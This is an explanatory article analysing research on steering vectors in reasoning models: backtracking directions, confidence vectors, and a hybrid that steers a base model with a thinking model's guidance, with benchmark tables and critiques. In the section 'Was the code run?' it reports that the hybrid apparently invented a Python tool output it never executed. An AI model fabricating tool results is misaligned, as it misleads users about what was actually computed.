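Ward and colleagues conclude that the vector represents something more abstract than a word, but the logit lens can't establish this. The next few layers might contain a simple rule that turns this direction into "Wait", and the logit lens would give the same result.

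### A direction that steers well and predicts poorly

If the thinking model uses this direction to decide when to backtrack, the direction should be active just before it backtracks and quiet elsewhere. Ward and colleagues looked at unsteered solutions and measured how far each layer-10 activation extends along the vector:

projection = v · (h − mean activation) / (length of v)

The projection was positive across much of the text, in many different contexts. The model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes didn't when it was present. These were case studies, so they don't measure how well the projection predicts backtracking.

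The researchers suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. This fits their observation that the vector works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. For example, suppose the model backtracks when three signals add up to more than 3. It doesn't backtrack with signals of (1.5, 0.2, 0.3), which total 2, but it does with (0.1, 1.6, 1.5), which total 3.2. The first signal alone is therefore a poor predictor of backtracking. But adding 2 to it in the first case raises the total to 4 and triggers backtracking, while adding 0.5 raises the total to only 2.5, which isn't enough.

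Alternatively, steering may push the activation further along the direction than it ever goes by itself. The experiment would then show what the later layers can respond to, but would be weaker evidence of what they normally respond to.

### What "repurposed" means

In their post, Ward and colleagues interpret the direction as a concept "upstream of backtracking" that the base model already tracks. On their account, only the thinking model has learned to backtrack in response to it.

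For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers. The first tracks some useful fact about the solution so far, and the second determines the score for "Wait". In the base model, no later layer connects them. Training changes a later layer so that it adds half of the first number to the second. Steering with the vector (2, 0) then raises the score for "Wait" by 1 in the thinking model but doesn't change it in the base model. The logit lens gives zero in both models because it skips that later layer.

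On this interpretation, the models share a representation, but the mechanism that acts on it is new. The study's conference listing is titled *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, and its abstract doesn't mention that the vector fails in the base model. The paper's own title uses "representations" instead of "mechanisms", which fits the results better.

Repurposing is compatible with both the "when" and the "how" answers. A new connection between a cue and backtracking changes when the model backtracks, but the experiment doesn't show whether the base model could already backtrack usefully once triggered. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence on this when they also appended "wait" to short answers from base models. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 29.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 44.8% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, both within the noise. So the word by itself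 doesn't seem to help a base model much, at least at the end of an answer.

The result may also depend on the thinking model having been distilled. Its training text was full of "Wait", and supervised training strengthens whatever existing signals help to predict the next word. If the base model already represented something that tends to come before a "Wait", training would probably make use of it. This need not happen in RL, which has no teacher's text to copy. A shared direction also doesn't mean that steering can turn the base model into the thinking model. When Venhoff and colleagues later tried steering with this same pair, they recovered almost none of the accuracy gap.

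### Doubt, or one trigger among several

An obvious candidate for the upstream concept is doubt. Ward and colleagues looked into whether their vector represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

Later work on other models makes the idea more plausible. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter thinking models, one of them distilled. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they appended a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9. They built one vector by subtracting the mean activation at low-confidence answers from the mean at high-confidence ones. For comparison, they built a second vector directly from behaviour, by subtracting the mean at answers where the model kept going from the mean at its final answers.

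Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next token was a backtracking word by 36 to 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34. The behaviour vector had about the same effect on backtracking but barely changed the confidence the models reported. Switching it from positive to negative moved reported confidence by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence vector.

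We would expect this if confidence comes first and backtracking follows from it. Under the logit lens, one model's confidence vector promotes words like "questionable" and "flawless", while the behaviour vectors promote words like "But" and "However". Like the confidence vector, Ward and colleagues' vector doesn't directly promote the backtracking words. A simple test would be whether it also changes R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reported confidence. Cheng and colleagues didn't examine base models, so their work doesn't show whether the confidence direction exists before reasoning training.

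Other results suggest that if doubt triggers backtracking, it is something other than uncertainty about the next token. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether changes of approach become more common as entropy rises, that is, as the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B they did not, and where there was a detectable relationship, changes became less common as entropy rose. Cheng and colleagues also found no significant relationship between entropy and whether a model stuck with its answer.

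The cue could also be that the model now has an answer to check. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained one network to describe the activations of Qwen3-1.7B in words and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions. About 60% of the descriptions from just before a paragraph of doubt contained the word "answer", compared with 22.5% before an ordinary paragraph. In a separate set of 1,000 solutions, the model's answer was already right before 42.6% of the doubting paragraphs. However, the descriptions sometimes included invented details, and the activations rebuilt from them captured only about 30% of the variance on reasoning text.

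The idea of several triggers is compatible with all of this, since doubt could be one of them. Cheng and colleagues' two vectors are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, yet they control backtracking about equally well. So at least two separate directions can control backtracking in the same model. Troitskii and colleagues also found some components for "wait" that were specific to the thinking model, in addition to the shared ones. More of these specific components were among those that suppress the word. Training may therefore have added new controls alongside the ones it repurposed.

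In Cheng and colleagues' distilled model, as in Ward and colleagues', the direction steered well but didn't track what the model did. The direction's correlation with whether Cheng and colleagues' model stuck with an answer was zero, compared with 0.49 and 0.64 in their other two models, whose training included RL. They suggest checking whether RL strengthens this link. The comparison includes only one distilled model, so the difference could have other causes.

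### Uncertainty and verification in other base models

Researchers have run the crossed test only for backtracking, and only on this pair of models. Nobody seems to have taken an uncertainty or verification vector from a base model and tried it on both the base model and its thinking model. Related evidence comes from experiments with other designs.

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied verification in a model trained with R1's recipe on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Switching off as few as three attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) could stop the model from verifying its answers. The researchers found similar components in the base model. This resembles repurposing, but the study covered a single narrow task and didn't use a steering vector.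 *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that thinking models' activations indicate whether an intermediate answer is correct, and that this signal is weaker in other models. Training may strengthen such a signal as well as connect it to new behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing steering in base models. They computed a reflection vector by taking activations just before "wait" and subtracting activations at identical tokens that were not followed by reflection. Unlike Ward and colleagues, they steered each model with its own vector. Steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled the length of its answers. It raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 27.5% to 36.9%.

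Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and length but didn't report how often the steered base models reflected, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that steering doesn't make a base model backtrack. Their starting scores were also low. Venhoff and colleagues, using a different prompt and grading method, measured 63.9% and 39.1% for the same two base models on the same benchmark without steering. Both figures are higher than Zhu and colleagues' steered scores, so some of the gain may come from clearer or more complete answers.

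In their other experiment, Zhu and colleagues cut off a distilled model's solutions just before "wait" and had Qwen2.5-1.5B continue them. It reflected 18.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% when it wrote the whole answer itself. A base model may need text that already reads like a thinking model's before it backtracks. A better test of the base model would be to steer Llama-3.1-8B partway through one of the thinking model's solutions and see whether the direction has any effect there.

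## How a hybrid of base and thinking model is built

Ward and colleagues steered with one vector for one behaviour, and the base model did not respond. The hybrid system of Venhoff and colleagues has a vector for each reasoning category found by the sparse autoencoder, such as planning or calculating, and a thinking model determines when to add them. In this approach, which they call constructive model diffing, they try to rebuild the difference between a base model and its thinking model from two parts, then measure how much of the performance they recover. The first part is the set of category vectors, each of which should make the base model carry out one kind of step. The second is a classifier that determines which vector to use and when.

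The training phase produces the vectors, and the generation phase uses them to answer test questions. Neither phase changes the weights of either model.

### Finding the disagreement positions

Training starts with 9,794 questions: 5,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, 3,500 broader questions from Natural Reasoning, 622 science problems from SciBench and 672 questions from TheoremQA. None of them appear in MATH500, the main test. But the MATH500 problems also come from MATH, which supplies about half the training questions, so the vectors can pick up patterns typical of that dataset, including the usual style of its solutions.

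The thinking model writes a solution of up to 2,048 tokens to each question. That limit may matter more for the distilled models, because DeepSeek's distillation samples in mathematics averaged about three times that length. A distilled model that learned to write solutions that long would often be cut off well before its answer, so anything it tends to do late in a solution, such as checking the result, would be rare in the training data.

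Next, the base model reads the thinking model's solution. At every position, the researchers compare the token the base model considers most likely with the one the thinking model actually wrote. A position where they differ is a disagreement position. Suppose the thinking model wrote "So x is 4. Let's check":

| Text so far | Thinking model's next token | Base model's prediction | Disagreement |
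|---|---|---|---|
| So x | is | is | No |
| So x is | 4 | 4 | No |
| So x is 4 | . | . | No |
| So x is 4. | Let's | The | Yes |
| So x is 4. Let's | check | check | No |

In the last row, the base model is given "Let's" even though it would have predicted "The". This is called teacher forcing, and it keeps one early difference from making every later token count as a difference. After "Let's", the base model predicts "check" without help.

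The researchers then assign each disagreement position a category by running the thinking model's activation at that position through the sparse autoencoder and picking the component with the highest score. In the example, the position where the thinking model wrote "Let's" might count as checking. To stop long solutions from dominating, they keep at most 64 positions per category from each solution.

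The autoencoder learned its categories from activations averaged over whole sentences, but here it labels single tokens, so some labels will describe the step poorly. The hybrid can tolerate this to a degree because the same labelling is used in training and in generation. For example, the "checking" vector is trained to produce whatever usually follows at positions labelled "checking", whether or not the name fits.

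### Training the vectors and the strength network

The experimenter now has a list of positions, each with a category and a target token. Training looks for one vector V_c per category c. It also trains a small network that sets the strength of the push at each position. If h is the base model's activation at the steering layer, the steered activation is

h' = h + α(h, c)·V_c

The steering layer is about 37% of the way through the base model, which is roughly layer 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The category comes from an autoencoder that reads a different layer in the thinking model. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B, the thinking model paired with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this is layer 4.

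The strength network works in two steps:

u = GELU(W h + b)

α(h, c) = softplus(w_c · u + b_c), where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

The first step, which all categories share, turns the activation into 512 numbers. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero. In the second step, each category has its own weights w_c and bias b_c, which combine the 512 numbers into one. Softplus then makes the result positive: −3 becomes about 0.05, 0 becomes 0.69 and 3 becomes 3.05. The network can therefore shrink a vector almost to zero but can't reverse its direction.

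With the ten categories of Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B, the vectors contain 10 × 1,536 = 15,360 numbers, while the strength network has about 792,000. The network still outputs only one number at each position, so it can't create a new direction, but that number can affect which word comes out. Suppose the base model's scores are 5 for "The", 4.5 for "Let's" and 3 for "Wait", and each unit of strength adds 0, 1 and 2 to them. "The" scores highest at strength 0, "Let's" at strength 1 and "Wait" at strength 2.

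| Strength | "The" | "Let's" | "Wait" | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | The |
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | Let's |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 | Wait |

So the same vector can lead to three different words. This weakens the argument that a handful of vectors is too small to hold much of the thinking model's skill, because the system has also learned from the thinking model's text how strongly to apply a vector in each context.

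Training adjusts the vectors and the strength network together. As with other optimised vectors, the loss ℓ_p at position p is the negative log of the probability that the steered base model gives the target token. If the unsteered base model gives "Let's" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. If steering raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The loss excludes positions where the models agree.

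A plain average over positions would favour the common categories. Instead, the researchers first average within each category and then across the categories in the batch:

L = (1/number of categories) × Σ_c (average of ℓ_p over the positions in category c)

If a batch has 90 calculating positions with an average loss of 1 and 10 checking positions with an average loss of 4, the plain average is 1.3. The balanced loss is 2.5, and each checking position has nine times the influence of each calculating one. Without balancing, training could reach a low loss by improving calculation and neglecting everything else.

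Training runs for up to ten passes through the data. After each pass, the researchers measure the loss on 995 validation questions, and they keep the version of each vector with the lowest loss. They stop early if no vector has improved for five passes in a row.

The base model and the hybrid get the same minimal prompt, which consists of "Answer the following question", the question, and "A:". Venhoff and colleagues chose it so that any reasoning would come from the vectors and not from the instructions. The thinking models are asked to reason step by step. Because the base model and the hybrid share a prompt, a difference in their performance can't come from the prompt, but simply asking the base model to show its work might achieve some of what the vectors do.

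### Choosing the best of three runs

Training results vary noticeably with the random seed, so Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors and strength networks for each pair of models. They built a hybrid from each set, ran it on 788 validation questions and kept the set whose hybrid recovered the largest share of the accuracy gap. They used only that set on the test benchmarks.

None of the 788 questions are in the benchmarks, so the choice doesn't leak test answers. But the published results are for the best of three attempts, and a single attempt would usually do somewhat worse. All nine pairs had the same three attempts, so this shouldn't by itself favour the RL-trained models over the distilled ones.

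### Generating an answer

To answer a new question, the hybrid repeats the following steps for each token:

1. Both models read the question and the text written so far, and each predicts the next token.
2. If the predictions match, the hybrid keeps that token and moves on.
3. If they differ, the autoencoder reads the thinking model's activation and returns a category.
4. The strength network reads the base model's activation and returns a strength for that category.
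5. The base model predicts the token again with the scaled category vector added, and the hybrid keeps the result.

The thinking model's own token never enters the text. In the earlier example, the base model predicts "The" after "So x is 4." and the thinking model predicts "Let's". After the hybrid adds the checking vector, the base model might write "Let's", "We", or still "The". Both models then continue from the token it writes.

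At unsteered positions, the hybrid writes the same token the thinking model would have written next. If steering also produced the thinking model's token wherever the base and thinking models disagree, the hybrid and the thinking model would write identical solutions, assuming both always choose their most likely token. The hybrid falls short only because steering sometimes produces a different token, which later text then builds on.

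Training doesn't prepare the vectors for this drift. During training, the base model always reads a solution the thinking model wrote. During generation, it reads the hybrid's own text, which may contain steps neither model would have taken alone. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and steering reproduces the thinking model's choice at 90% of disagreements. If the models disagree on 12% of tokens, about six tokens will differ from the thinking model's choices, and if they disagree on 23%, about 12 will. Most of these differences are probably harmless, but when the models disagree more often, the hybrid has more chances to go wrong, even with equally good vectors.

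Disagreement between the two models can flag an error as well as the right moment for a new kind of step. If the base model is about to write 7 × 8 = 54 and the thinking model predicts 56, they disagree exactly where the mistake occurs. The calculating vector doesn't contain the number 56, but the small shift it causes may be enough to produce 56 if that was already the base model's second most likely answer. In that case, the thinking model's prediction has identified an error, which is a larger contribution than signaling when to calculate.

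### How often and where it steers

Venhoff and colleagues report how often each hybrid steers. The three thinking models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B are the easiest to compare. These are the figures for MATH500:

| Thinking model | Training | Tokens steered | Most common categories, with their share of steered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%), numeric calculation steps (12%), case-by-case evaluation (9%) |
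| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%), problem framing (22%), starting a computation (15%) |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 22.7% | Arithmetic steps (27%), meta-cognitive check-ins (18%), recalling standard equations (16%) |

The hybrid steers wherever the models disagree, so the third column also measures how much each thinking model differs from the base model. The RL-trained model disagrees with the base model about half as often as the other two do. The pattern is the same for the smaller models, where the hybrids steer 5% to 6% of tokens with RL-trained models and 12% to 13% with distilled ones. We would expect this if RL mostly reinforces text the base model could already write. However, the disagreements may be about style as much as reasoning, since the distilled models have learned to imitate R1's style.

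Backtracking is not among the most common categories for any pair, although the earlier steering work focused mainly on it. With the RL-trained models, most of the steering goes to calculating, planning and stating answers. A large part of what these hybrids recover probably comes from ordinary steps.

The figures also show a weakness in the labelling for one distilled model, R1-Distill-14B. On MATH500, 82% of its steered tokens fall under "Problem Restatement" and another 17% under "Metacognitive Markers". It seems unlikely that four-fifths of the steered tokens involve restating the problem, so the autoencoder probably gives the same label to many different kinds of step. If so, one vector is used for all of those steps, and the choice of category contributes almost nothing. This could lower that hybrid's accuracy even if the base model has the necessary skills.

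The average strengths are less informative, because doubling a vector and halving its strength leaves the steering unchanged, and training can produce either version. The averages range from about 0.26 for the Llama-based pair to about 10 for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, but this doesn't mean one hybrid is steered nearly 40 times as strongly.

### A worked example

Venhoff and colleagues illustrate the hybrid with a MATH500 problem that the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, gets wrong by itself. The thinking model is Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. The task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, where a, b and c are real numbers such that |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 1.

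The hybrid begins by writing out the condition at both ends of the interval and in the middle:

- At x = 0: |c| ≤ 1
- At x = 1/2: |a/4 + b/2 + c| ≤ 1
- At x = 1: |a + b + c| ≤ 1

It then proposes to solve the problem with Python and reports a maximum of 1. The unsteered base model settles on a wrong answer, but the hybrid writes that "this seems to be an underestimation" and goes back to work through the conditions by hand. It tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, finds that all three conditions hold, and answers 8 + 8 + 1 = 17.

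The answer is correct. The polynomial 8x² − 8x + 1 equals 1 at x = 0, −1 at x = 1/2 and 1 at x = 1. These three values alone don't bound the polynomial between those points, but it can be rewritten as 8(x − 1/2)² − 1. When x is between 0 and 1, (x − 1/2)² is between 0 and 1/4, so the polynomial stays between −1 and 1.

It remains to show that no other polynomial does better. Writing f(x) for ax² + bx + c and solving for the coefficients gives

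a = 2f(0) − 4f(1/2) + 2f(1)

b = −3f(0) + 4f(1/2) − f(1)

c = f(0)

Since each value of f lies between −1 and 1, |a| can be at most 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, |b| at most 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and |c| at most 1. The total can't exceed 17.

The hybrid's solution contains neither of these arguments. It includes remarks that other combinations could be tried and that 17 seems to be the maximum, but no explanation of where 8, −8 and 1 came from. They may have come from memory, since 8x² − 8x + 1 is a well-known polynomial (a shifted Chebyshev polynomial) and MATH500 is an old and widely copied benchmark.

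Smaller models from the same family show evidence of such memorisation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model did this for any problem in a newer benchmark. If Qwen2.5-32B has also seen this problem, steering may have helped it recall the answer rather than work it out. Even then, the self-check would be useful, because without it the hybrid might have given 1 as its final answer.

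The hybrid steered about 12% of the tokens in this solution, using six categories. Their names refer to calculating, breaking the problem down, structuring steps, deducing relationships and generating candidate answers. None refers to checking or backtracking, but the solution contains a clear self-check. We can't determine from a single example whether one of the other vectors triggered it or the base model produced it on its own once steering had led it to that point.

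### Was the code run?

The published solution proposes using Python, then shows the markers "[runs code]" and "[tool output]", and then reports a maximum of 1. The procedure has no step for running code, and the base model writes every token, with or without steering. The markers are probably shorthand for code that the model wrote, followed by an output that it made up.

This would be typical of the model family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes writing code as an established habit of Qwen2.5 base models. It counts how often Qwen2.5-7B writes code when it answers reasoning problems, and suggests that RL with correct rewards steers the model towards ordinary language. A model trained on many programs printed with their results will readily continue a program with a plausible result. The wrong value fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a real optimiser can also stop at a poor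 solution.

The final answer doesn't depend on the code either way, because the hybrid rejects the result and tries values without code. But if the hybrid made up the output, the self-check in the example corrects a mistake the hybrid had just made.

### What the thinking model contributes

It would be misleading to describe the hybrid as a base model with a few vectors added. The thinking model contributes at both stages:

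- **During training**, it supplies the sentences from which the autoencoder learns the categories, and the target tokens. Through those tokens it shapes both the vectors and the strength network.
- **During generation**, it supplies the positions to steer and the category at each one. The strength comes from the trained network, which reads only the base model's activation.

The base model supplies all the words. In the October 2025 version of the study, Venhoff and colleagues argued that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to determine suitable tokens across hundreds of different problems, so steering must be activating something the base model already has. This argument has some support, since choosing one of ten categories conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, while specifying one of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary takes about 17.

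But if the thinking model's choice is usually among the base model's ten most likely tokens, about 3.3 bits would in principle be enough to identify it. The categories aren't designed to encode this choice, and they are unlikely to do so perfectly. Still, a fair estimate of the information passed between the models has to include the position signal and the learned strengths as well as the vectors.

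For two models of the same size, the hybrid needs a little more than twice as much computation per token as the thinking model alone. Both models have to process every token, and at each disagreement the base model has to recompute the layers above the steering layer. Anyone who has the thinking model and wants correct answers is normally better off using it alone. The hybrid is meant for measurement, and its accuracy is of interest because the base model has to write every token itself.

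## How much of the thinking model's gain the hybrid recovers

With RL-trained thinking models, the hybrid recovers about three quarters of the accuracy gap. With distilled ones it recovers less than a tenth. Venhoff and colleagues measured this for nine pairs of models on MATH500, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on held-out MATH, another 1,000 problems from the same source as MATH500 that the researchers had not used to train the vectors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers. These are the shares of the gap recovered:

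| Thinking model | Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Held-out MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RL-trained** | | | | | |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 95.2% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 67.5% |
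| **Distilled** | | | | | |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | −1.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | −2.6% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 19.7% |
| **Both** | | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 19.9% |

The twelve RL results average 76.4%, which matches the published 76%. The twelve distilled results average 8.5%, but the study's abstract gives 11%. Adding QwQ-32B's three results brings the average to 10.7%, so the 11% apparently includes QwQ-32B as a distilled model, even though its training ended with RL.

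Averaging the percentages gives a pair with a small gap as much weight as a pair with a large one. Dividing the total points the hybrids gained by the total gap instead gives 73% for the RL-trained models and 7% for the distilled ones, so the contrast doesn't depend on the method of averaging.

Across all three benchmarks, the hybrids that recover much of the thinking model's gain steer about 5% to 12% of tokens, compared with 12% to 29% for the others.

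### What the averages hide

On held-out MATH, recovery falls from 107% for the smallest RL-trained model to 49% for the two largest, mostly because the larger thinking models improved much more over their base models. At 0.5B, the base model scores 28.8%, the hybrid 39.2% and the thinking model 38.5%. At 32B, the scores are 65.7%, 80.6% and 95.9%. The 32B hybrid gained more points over its base model than the 0.5B hybrid did (14.9 against 10.4), but the thinking model's gain was 30.2 points at 32B and only 9.7 at 0.5B.

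The small hybrid recovers 107% of the gain because it answered seven more questions out of 1,000 than its thinking model. That difference is well within chance, so it doesn't show that the hybrid is better. The thinking models also sampled with some randomness, while the base models and hybrids always chose their most likely token. The randomness may have lowered a small model's score by a few points.

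For the two larger RL-trained models, the hybrid recovers 88% and 94% of the gain on GSM8K but between 49% and 60% on the two MATH sets. So for the models that gained most from RL, the "when" answer has good support on easy problems and weaker support on harder ones. RL may have taught these models something that a few vectors can't reproduce. But harder problems also tend to need longer solutions, which give the hybrid more chances to write a token that disrupts its reasoning.

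Some of the base scores look too low. Qwen2.5-32B scores 69.5% on GSM8K, below both Qwen2.5-14B (77.3%) and Qwen2.5-7B (71.5%), and it scores slightly below them on MATH500 too. The 32B model is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic than a model less than a quarter of its size, so the minimal prompt probably lowers its score, perhaps because the model answers without writing out its working. If the prompt does lower the score, a better prompt would also have produced part of the 26 points that the RL hybrid gains on GSM8K.

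### Three thinking models with the same base model

The three 32B pairs share a base model and a prompt, so the prompt can't explain the difference between them. Their thinking models also score about the same. Each cell gives the accuracy of the base model, the hybrid and the thinking model, in that order.

| Thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Held-out MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 65.7 / 80.6 / 95.9 |
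| R1-Distill-32B | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 65.7 / 69.7 / 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 | 65.6 / 70.9 / 98.0 |

The best evidence in the study comes from MATH500, where steering with Open-Reasoner-Zero adds 20.7 points and steering with either of the others adds 5.4. The gaps between the base and thinking models are nearly equal, so gap size doesn't explain the difference in the share recovered.

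The GSM8K results are a little puzzling, though. If a better prompt would lift Qwen2.5-32B well above 69%, an easy gain was available to all three hybrids, but two of them got only a small part of it. The hybrid with R1-Distill-32B scores 78.4%, about the same as the unsteered 14B base model. Perhaps the vectors trained on Open-Reasoner-Zero's solutions make the base model lay out its work in an orderly way, and the other vectors don't. That would be a real effect of steering, but less interesting than recovering a thinking model's skills.

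Venhoff and colleagues also compare the two 1.5B pairs and call them matched in size, but the pairs differ in most other ways. The base model for R1-Distill-1.5B is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining and scores 66.5% on MATH500 without steering. Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B scores 58.6% after its RL training. The 1.5B comparison therefore adds little to the 32B one.

### The loss during vector training

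The study's second piece of evidence is the loss, which measures how well the vectors learned to reproduce the thinking models' tokens. The researchers tracked it on the validation questions, MATH500, and 500 GSM8K questions. On all three sets, the vectors for the RL-trained models reached a substantially lower loss than those for the distilled models, with QwQ-32B in between.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the RL vectors push the base model towards the reasoning categories more effectively. But the final loss also depends on how likely the target tokens were before steering. For example, if the base model gives an RL-trained model's token a probability of 0.2 and steering doubles it to 0.4, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.92. If it gives a distilled model's token a probability of 0.02 and steering raises it to 0.1, the loss falls from 3.91 to 2.30. The second vector reduces the loss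 more but still ends with the higher loss. To compare the vectors fairly, we would also need the loss without steering.

Such a difference in starting points would support the idea that RL stays close to the base model, but it wouldn't show that the base model lacks the distilled models' skills.

The loss and the recovery are different measurements of the same vectors, though the abstract describes them as independent findings that agree. If a vector rarely produces the right token, the loss will be higher and the hybrid's accuracy lower, whatever the reason.

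### Four controls

To find out which parts of the hybrid matter, the researchers randomised one or more of them at a time for Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. The figures are averages over GSM8K and MATH500. Where there are two figures, the first is for the 1.5B model.

| Version of the hybrid | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Complete | about 77% for both |
| Random category at each steered position | 20% to 28% |
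| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories, with only the learned strengths left | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% |

The two controls with random vectors show that not just any disturbance at the right moments would help, and that the strength network can't produce the gains without useful directions to scale.

Oddly, randomising both the vectors and the categories does less damage (−8%) than randomising the vectors alone (−28%). This may be because the correct categories keep the hybrid pushing in the same few meaningless directions, whereas random categories spread the pushes out. The difference could also be noise, since the smaller model's gap is about 21 points and 20% of that is only about four points of accuracy.

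Choosing the steering category at random still recovers a quarter to a third as much of the gain as the complete hybrid. Lucky choices can't explain much of this, because there are 10 categories for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. The vectors probably share some effect, such as generally making the model more likely to write out its working carefully. The rest of the gain depends on choosing the right category, which supports the idea that the vectors also have different effects.

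Timing matters less for the larger model than the "when" answer suggests. The 32B hybrid still recovers 28% of the thinking model's gain when it steers at random positions, mostly where the base and thinking models agree. Some of the hybrid's improvement must therefore come from the vectors' general effect on the text.

Venhoff and colleagues ran these controls only on RL pairs, so we don't know whether choosing the right category makes any difference for the distilled pairs. They also didn't try a single vector trained on all disagreement positions. If that vector recovered most of the 77%, the division into kinds of reasoning would hardly matter. The random-category control is a harsher test, because it uses each vector in places it was never trained for.

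### Which kinds of step the hybrids produce

As with the 32B hybrid described earlier, most of the steering in the smaller RL hybrids is for ordinary mathematical work. On MATH500, 36% of the 0.5B hybrid's steered tokens are for algebraic manipulation, 28% for stating answers and 16% for symbolic derivation. The 1.5B hybrid's largest categories are substituting and computing (19%), explaining what something does (17%) and planning (17%). For the 7B hybrid, announcing the next part of the analysis accounts for 29%, and two kinds of calculation together account for 40%.

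None of the four RL-trained models' 45 categories is specifically for backtracking, doubt or checking. The closest is "Evaluating Options", for sentences that accept or reject a possibility. But QwQ-32B and every distilled model have at least one category for pausing, doubting or checking. R1-Distill-1.5B, for example, has "Acknowledging Uncertainty", "Reevaluation Signals" and "Validating reasoning steps".

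The RL-trained models may still reconsider. Hu and colleagues tracked responses containing expressions such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" while training Open-Reasoner-Zero. Around step 680, they noticed more pronounced reflection in the text, and rewards and response lengths began to rise faster. The sparse autoencoder had only 10 or 15 categories, so it may have grouped such sentences with a more common type.

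Still, the high recovery comes from models that mostly write orderly, textbook-like solutions, and RL can also produce a different style. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an intermediate version of R1-Zero that interrupted its own algebra with "Wait, wait", without having imitated a teacher. Nobody has tried the hybrid on an RL-trained model that reconsiders that often, so it isn't clear that the 76% would apply to one.

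### New steps or unfamiliar wording?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude from the contrast that RL teaches a model to make better use of the steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches it new ones, which their summary for general readers calls "genuinely new skills". They suggest that the larger distilled pairs do better because larger base models already know more of the teacher's steps.

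They reach this conclusion by elimination. They argue that the two kinds of thinking model perform about equally well at comparable sizes and have taxonomies of similar quality, so the difference must lie in the vectors. But performance differs widely at 1.5B, where the thinking models score 93.4% and 58.6% on MATH500. The taxonomy scores, as explained earlier, can't be compared between models. And even if the difference does lie in the vectors, they could fail for reasons other than a missing skill. The researchers acknowledge that the low recovery might reflect the limits of their optimisation.

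The categories give some reason to doubt the "new skills" reading. In the Llama-based pair, the three most common on MATH500 are restating the question, calculation steps and arithmetic, together making up 60% of the steered tokens. In the R1-Distill-32B pair, the most common is evaluating expressions. Base models can already restate questions and do arithmetic. If most of the steering is toward steps like these and the hybrid barely improves, something other than a missing kind of step is probably involved.

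One possible explanation is the thinking models' wording. A typical restatement from R1-Distill-8B begins "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out", while Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B writes "Let's break down the problem step by step". The second is closer to what a base model would normally write after "A:". When the phrases are unfamiliar, most of a vector's effect may go toward producing them, which does nothing for accuracy.

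However, two steps with the same label can differ in substance. The distilled models often split up arithmetic, for example by turning 4210 × 9.36 into 4210 × 9 + 4210 × 0.36. A base model that seldom does this might be able to multiply, but not with this method. The labels are too coarse for us to tell which differences matter.

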